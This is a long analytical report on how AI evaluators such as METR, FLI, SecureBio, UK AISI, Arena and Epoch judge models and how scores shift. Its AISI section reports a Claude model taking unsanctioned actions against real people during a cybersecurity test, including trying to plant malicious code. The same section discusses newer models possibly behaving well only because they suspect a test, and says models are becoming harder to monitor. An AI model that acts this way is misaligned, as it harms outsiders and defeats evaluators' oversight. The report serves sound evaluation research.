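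Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

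METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage reassuring answers. One table had a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely", and Anthropic sent them follow-up messages. It reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also distrusted people's estimates of how much AI helps them, because the programmers in its 2025 trial had got this wrong.

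METR also objected that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose the overall direction.

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The March verdict was about sabotage, so this one didn't reverse it. METR had criticised a staff survey in March too, but in May a survey was Anthropic's main evidence.

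### Two reviews of the same report

METR published each of the spring reviews in two versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. In March, one version covered the report Anthropic sent on February 11 and the other covered a revision from March 3. In May, the original review covered Anthropic's report as of April 27, and the updated review covered the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

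The main difference between the May versions concerns one employee in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic had written that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it then told METR privately that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR considered the public statement inaccurate. The correct summary was that fifteen people had put the chance of Opus 4.6 meeting the threshold below 50% and one hadn't answered.

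METR called this a significant problem in its original review. It removed this problem and a minor one from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording. The revision was therefore a product change, with Anthropic's report as the product. Removing the problems improved the mark for adequacy of information, although METR had learned nothing new about Claude and reached the same overall conclusion in both versions.

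METR told readers to rely on the original review because it covers the report "as originally received". This advice makes sense because the updated review gave Anthropic credit for changes it hadn't yet made in public. The updated review's summary also lists no problems with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and readers have to check a footnote or the appendix to learn about the employee who never answered. If an evaluator publishes only its final opinion, it will seem to have found fewer problems the more of them get fixed in response to its feedback.

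In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions before publication. METR published only one finished review, with an appendix on the process.

### The August report and METR's October review

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

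Anthropic's argument had also changed. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead claims that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which was close to METR's main worry in March.

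Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test whether an argument is coherent, but it is a weak check on the facts the argument relies on. The models and the argument were new, so the review was a fresh judgement rather than a revision of the March verdict.

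### November 2026: low risk, but possibly past the threshold

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on November 5. From mid-August to late October it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

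METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the danger that METR had considered in May. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private accounts of this threshold differed. The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. It suggested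 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's May and November verdicts are compatible. By November, the models were newer, METR had seen far more evidence, and Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. The November verdict also has two separate parts, one on how likely a catastrophe is and one on how much AI is speeding up research. A threshold that works as an early warning should be crossed while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

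The other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was METR's own investigation of that speed-up. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on this measure was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

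METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. If the overall rate had doubled, AI alone would have multiplied the old rate by about 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1). If the overall rate had tripled, that factor would be about 2.6 (1 + 0.8 × 2). The published numbers therefore give results on both sides of a factor of two, which justifies little more than the word "plausible".

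AP (2026) reported the finding without its limit to well-specified tasks, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic's formal power over what METR published shrank during 2026, but its effect on the published evidence grew.

| Date | What METR published | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
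| May 8 | Review of the February report's section on automated R&D | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| September 1 | Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final text |
| October 20 | Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| November 5 | Review of the August report's section on automated R&D, and METR's own assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment |

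In May, METR wrote that it wanted companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact. Anthropic moved to such terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices and that the company would have no veto over their findings. Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR's October 20 review was still subject to the old veto because METR had agreed to do it before the announcement.

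Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let evaluators see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR had set out its own approach to risk assessments a day earlier. Under that approach, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

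A veto is the stronger power, and it can influence a review without being used, because a reviewer who fears it may soften the text. In May, Anthropic at least let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so the public could have noticed if the review had been blocked. Readers lost more information to redactions in November, largely because METR had seen more. The October review used only Anthropic's report, whereas the November assessment used internal data that Anthropic didn't want competitors to have.

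### What readers can check without the evidence

In March, METR found that the text Anthropic had redacted from its public report had little influence on METR's conclusions, but in November it had to tell readers almost the opposite. For the March review, METR read all five redacted passages. It thought four were labelled correctly or nearly so, and it wanted a fuller label on the fifth.

Readers of the November assessment can still see which conclusions rest on hidden material, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. They can also check whether METR's wording fits the ranges it gives, as with the factor of two, and compare Anthropic's public statement in August with METR's account of the private one. Later models will provide another test, since progress at twice the old rate should eventually show in public results. The choice of comparison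 will matter, though, because the estimate for all developers is lower.

But they can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different verdict from the same material, and outsiders couldn't tell which verdict was better. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

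In September, Cotra (2026) had argued against evaluations of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust them on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell the rigorous ones from those too friendly to the companies. Cotra was speaking for herself, not METR. The November assessment falls well short of her standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

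### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

METR's independence matters more when it can show less evidence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that free use of a company's models is worth a significant amount of money, and that $10 million of METR's funding came through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

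METR states in its general policy that it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't mitigate. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict but doesn't remove it.

The reviews give mixed evidence on whether METR is too friendly to Anthropic. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026, and on automated research in May and November. An overly friendly reviewer would have done that, but so would an impartial one if the risks were low. METR's criticisms are more informative, because friendliness doesn't explain them well. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, and it later suggested that the company's models might have passed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said they were below. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because even in the November assessment Anthropic could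 decline individual requests for information.

### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote after the November assessment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. Brinsa reports that he also conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that might help rival labs speed up.

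On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's policy allows this, since the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. But the announcement does not settle whether METR was right that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

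## Telling a changed model from a changed test

METR's reviews of Anthropic covered different models and arguments, so they are a poor guide to whether anything got better or worse. Some evaluators publish results that look much easier to compare, because they update the same index every few months or repeat the same questions every few weeks. Even then, a score can change because the evaluator altered the test. It can also change because newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes good results particularly hard to interpret.

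### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of the nonprofit's report card on AI companies. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence on each company and grades it in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The overall score averages the experts' assessments on the American scale, where a D is worth 1.0, a C 2.0 and a C+ 2.3. Four companies got these results in the last three editions:

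| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

The institute changed the index over the same period:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
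| Companies | 7 | 8 (Alibaba Cloud added) | 9 (Mistral added) |
| Last date for evidence | June 24, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |

The totals understate how much the indicators changed. For December 2025, the Future of Life Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, added a different group of safety benchmarks and three indicators on voluntary commitments, and moved lobbying to another area. In July 2026 it kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The panel also changed. Two reviewers joined for December, then two left and one joined before July. The new companies matter less, because reviewers grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve.

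OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in July 2026 means almost nothing. Its score dropped by 0.03, which happened to take it across the grade boundary. On a panel of seven, replacing one reviewer with somebody who grades a fifth of a point lower would be enough to cause that drop. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but remained a C, so the index's trend row has a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google. Readers can see this discrepancy because the institute prints the scores to two decimal places. But it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much a change of panel affected the average.

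OpenAI's earlier rise, from 2.10 to 2.31, was partly due to its own work. Its grade for risk assessment went from C to B on the same six indicators, and the institute credited it with assessing a wider set of risks in more detail than its peers. In the same edition, its grade for current harms fell from B to C-. The institute had replaced the tests in that area, but reviewers also wanted OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides among users, and the published grades don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

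Meta has the best claim to have earned its new grade. Its score rose by 0.22 between December and July, while the scores of the other seven companies in both editions fell. A more lenient panel would probably have raised some of those scores too. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework. But Meta also answered the institute's survey in 2026, after the December edition had advised it to. Survey answers can include practices that are years old, so part of the rise may come from new evidence about existing practices.

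xAI did the opposite. It answered the survey for December 2025 but not for July 2026, and its grade for information sharing went from C to D. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI is responsible for its own silence, but the lower grade doesn't show how far its safety practices got worse and how far reviewers simply knew less about them.

Scores for companies outside the table changed even more strangely. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. In the December 2025 edition, the institute praised DeepSeek's employees for speaking more openly about AI risks and commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, but that hardly explains why the score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half. Scores in general rose in that edition and fell in July 2026. A stricter panel could explain the fall, but so could a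 real decline in the companies' safety practices, since the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally.

Some companies have responded to the index by giving the Future of Life Institute more information. In July 2025, the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had completed the survey and shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade slightly just by responding. This is a reasonable reward for openness, but it means a better grade doesn't always indicate safer conduct.

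### SecureBio's repeated tests

SecureBio avoids most of these problems by keeping its test unchanged. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts that specialists wrote by hand and sorted into three tiers. The first has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse. The second has 149 on research that is useful but open to misuse, which models should refuse unless the user is a verified scientist. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are close to the boundary, and models should answer all of them. Each model gets one score for refusing the first two tiers and another for answering the third.

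The team puts every prompt to each model ten times. If the developer's filter blocks the request, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise three smaller AI models vote on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. On July 2, 2026, the team repeated the test on four models it had first tested only weeks earlier. The prompts and grading were identical, but the share of hazardous prompts refused was not:

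| Model | First run | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini went from last place to second. Its first score was correct when the team measured it, but anyone who still ruled Gemini out because of that score would have been relying on an outdated verdict. The four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by about two points at most, so Gemini had become stricter about dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones.

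SecureBio has run the test regularly since October 6, 2026, so it caught the early-November jump in Claude Opus 5.5's score on harmless prompts, from about 37% to 57%. If SecureBio still runs each prompt ten times, chance alone would rarely move that score by more than four points. A grading fault is also unlikely, because most other models' scores stayed flat over the same weeks and the change came from the developer's filters, whose blocks SecureBio records without using the grading models.

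A launch-day score can't show when a safeguard changed, whether the developer adjusted the filter or the model, or what the change made worse. Opus 5.5 kept refusing about 99% of hazardous prompts while answering more of the harmless ones, a good result on both measures that matter to SecureBio. Grok 4.7 also answered slightly more harmless prompts during October, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio also traced that fall to a change in filtering. Consumer Reports once retested a Tesla after a braking update for much the same reason, but an AI developer can change its filters without telling anyone.

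The test checks only whether a reply contains the requested substance, not whether the information is correct or would help an attacker, and it doesn't include attempts to break the safeguards. Developers who have access to the prompts could train their models on them, though the team keeps a hidden set to detect this. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, but according to Marshall and colleagues, funders had no role in the design or the analysis.

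### Better behaviour or better test-spotting?

A fixed test can still mislead if a new model recognises it. This became an active dispute after July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an uninvolved developer's software project. AISI found no real-world harm.

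Later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 on a follow-up test by AISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly specified target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

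Anthropic and AISI shared their findings with each other, then published their analyses on the same day, October 23. They agreed that the newer models behaved better but disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training, meaning training to act as the developer intends, may have contributed. AISI replied, in effect, that it couldn't tell, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. A model that suspects this might behave well only for the test.

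AISI has good grounds for caution. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning mentioned it far more often. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in a replay of the July incident, but AISI's researchers read the transcripts and thought it might have held back partly because it suspected a test. Checking a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

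But there is evidence for Anthropic's explanation too. When the newer Claude models held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5, when it held back, did so mostly because of practical obstacles. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test and attempted delivery in most of its runs. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in any of its 300 runs. If written suspicion of a test were the whole explanation, Opus 5.5 would have had to write it down in nearly every run. AISI still has reason for doubt, mainly because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and may give respectable reasons for holding back in order to pass it.

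Anthropic looks for this unwritten awareness with tools that examine a model's internal workings. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company's technical documentation, where these figures appear, for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is right, because a model that recognises a third of tests and behaves well only in those would be a serious problem for an evaluator, while one that recognises every test but behaves the same outside them would not.

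The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's figures for the same models were 60% and 0.3%. The two organisations counted different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only AISI's figures would think Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

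Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack thinking nobody will get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. AISI still recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real people in July.

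A developer could reasonably call it unfair that UK AISI counts bad results against a model even when the model suspects a test, but doubts good results for the same reason. AISI has at least been consistent. Earlier in 2026, it found that two Claude models refused to help with safety work less often than their predecessors had, and it gave the same warning that they might be behaving differently because they recognised the test. The asymmetry also makes sense for a body that worries most about missing a danger. Still, no favourable result from this kind of test could settle the matter, and Anthropic might have improved its training considerably without being able to prove it. AISI is sharing the July transcripts with METR for an independent review, which may help explain the incident but can't by itself show how newer models behave when they don't suspect a test.

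### Running both tests on both models

The best way to separate a changed model from a changed test is to run the old and new versions of the test on the old and new models. Take an invented evaluator that gave a model a safety score of 60. The developer then releases a new model, the evaluator introduces a new test that is harder to recognise, and the published score becomes 62. It looks as if hardly anything has happened. The full set of results could be this:

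| | Old model | New model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| New test | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Effect of the new test | −10 | −18 | |

The evaluator would have published only the 60 and the 62. The other two scores show that the new model is better on both tests and that the new test is harsher, since an unchanged model scores ten points lower on it.

The new model also gains eight points less on the new test than on the old one. If the tests differ only in how easy they are to recognise, those eight points are a rough estimate of how much of the improvement on the old test came from recognising it. If they differ in other ways, the developer may have trained on the old questions, or the new ones may cover something at which the model improved less. An evaluator can't tell from the table which explanation is right, and so should change as little as possible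 between versions of the test.

The eight points also need a large sample, because they combine the noise in four scores. If each score comes from 200 separate random requests, the 95% margin of error on the eight points is

1.96 × √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 200) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points, so they could easily be luck. The evaluator would need about 530 requests per score before a gap of eight points stood out. The new model's 12-point gain on the new test is easier to establish, with a margin of about ten points at the original sample size.

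METR did part of this when it changed its task suite and ran some models on both the old and new tasks. The Future of Life Institute could do it with little extra work, because it publishes the evidence behind each edition. It could ask the 2026 panel to grade the December 2025 evidence again, first with the old indicators and then with the new ones. For the Claude dispute, AISI would need a second test realistic enough that even the newest models rarely suspect they are being tested, and would then have to run Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 on both tests. AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations.

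The old model also has to be available. SecureBio found that the Gemini 3.1 Pro available in July refused far more than the one from a few weeks before, so a model's name doesn't guarantee that it is the same version. To repeat an old test, an evaluator needs the developer to preserve the earlier version, including its filters.

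## Bias charges over Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and a US test of DeepSeek

A developer can change a model after an evaluator has tested it, or submit a version that the public never gets. Meta submitted such a version in April 2025, and the resulting argument became the most thoroughly documented bias charge against an AI evaluator. Like most such charges, it concerned a first verdict and the rules behind it, and few people have publicly called a revised AI score biased.

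### Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now just called Arena, started as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. The chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

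where S_A and S_B are the two models' scores. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, but a model 17 points ahead should win only about 52%.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena in second place with 1,417 points. Researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this broke no explicit Arena rule. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, told the site that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

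People mostly accused Meta, but Arena had let it enter a customised version of Maverick. Within days Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the public version. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the first entry was customised. The public version placed behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranked it 32nd.

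Arena had counted the votes correctly. The first score was right for the experimental model, but readers had taken it for the product's score.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made the broader charge that Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers examined about two million votes on 243 models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google and none from academic labs between January and March.

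Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which develops competing models and would gain from tighter rules. They disclose this and say they began looking into Arena because one of Cohere's models seemed to get fewer votes than its big rivals. Their co-authors came from universities including Princeton and Stanford.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result on average, even if all the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The 95% confidence intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 points. If errors of that size were normally distributed, the best of two identical copies would on average score 6 points above their true level, the best of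 ten 17 points above and the best of 27 about 22 points above.

Arena replied that the intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise.

The paper's larger estimates have much weaker support. In a summary of its findings, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Both figures come from simulations, but they can't describe the same situation, because the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second requires one of about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

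The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If a developer's versions really differ, choosing the best one gives it a model that Arena's voters prefer, and more votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which finished 38 points apart. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the developer then releases that model, and if what pleases Arena's voters is also what other users need. Llama 4 failed the first condition, and a version tuned for conversation may well fail the second.

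New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. If the score is 20 points too high after 2,000 private votes and Arena pools those with 2,000 new ones, it would still be roughly 10 points too high. Leaving out the private votes would remove the whole error at once.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Some of the factual disagreements are smaller than they look. Arena said the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download even though their developers haven't published everything used to make them. The two shares total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

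Arena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer could test multiple versions. The earlier rules evidently hadn't made this clear, so a small lab might not have known it had the option.

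Another complaint was that large developers got more training data. A developer whose model appears in more comparisons sees more of the users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. So the experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points the data adds on the real leaderboard.

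The authors made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 30, 2026, adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private scores only to the developer, who can withdraw a version during testing |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at once | No fixed cap |
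| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Show models to users in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models; Arena reweights the votes to compensate |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

The last change mattered because the paper had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had only 47. Arena also added its own safeguards. A developer that wants a public score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule would have prevented Meta's first entry from counting as Maverick's score. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a score as "preliminary" if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, until the model has enough new votes.

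Arena's promise to share data has become vaguer. In the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. The current policy says Arena releases "a fraction" of the data it collects.

Arena now also has a financial conflict of interest that was much less visible in the original dispute. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue from them was $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that Arena ranks can also be its customers, which gives critics a reason to examine its revisions closely.

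Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which it has kept since July 2025, explains some of those revisions well. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed its score for how well AI agents respond to correction. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose two models each give 100 replies. One makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, and the other makes one mistake and doesn't fix it. The first would have scored 80% and the second zero. The new score counts every reply that Arena can judge, so the second model should come out ahead. Arena acknowledged that the old score had missed an advantage of the newest frontier models. The change would help some of the companies most likely to pay Arena, but readers can judge the reason for it.

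According to another entry, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards on July 12, 2026, using only votes from July 1 onwards. It gave no reason and no before-and-after figures. Anthropic might have changed the model, or Arena might have found a fault in the June votes, but readers can't tell which from the entry.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

The main complaint about FrontierMath was about who had paid for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced this set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, The Decoder reported. Epoch did not disclose until around that time that OpenAI had funded the test.

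The charge came from a contractor for Epoch, not a competitor with a model to promote. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems. The contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that they hadn't known about OpenAI's role and that most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and had asked for it before the November announcement. But the agreement had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains Epoch's public silence, but not why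 so many contributors were not told.

A more serious suspicion was that OpenAI had used its access to raise o3's score. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems and said they had downloaded them only after the training data was final. Outsiders couldn't check this, and Epoch was relying partly on a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

Epoch kept a set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. If a model does much better on the problems its developer could see than on equally hard ones it couldn't, the developer's access is a likely reason. Such a test needs a fairly large hidden set. With 50 hidden problems, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison could detect memorisation of most of the problems but not a modest advantage.

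Epoch promised to improve its disclosure for future work, including a harder set of problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. It kept OpenAI's funding, which is defensible because hard problems are expensive to produce, but this means readers depend on the hidden set and on Epoch's openness about the contract.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The first reason to suspect bias in the American government's first major test of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the announcement. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI, the testing centre, is part of Lutnick's department. The White House had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's stated mission includes advancing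 American leadership in AI. It therefore has an obvious interest in finding that the Chinese models are worse.

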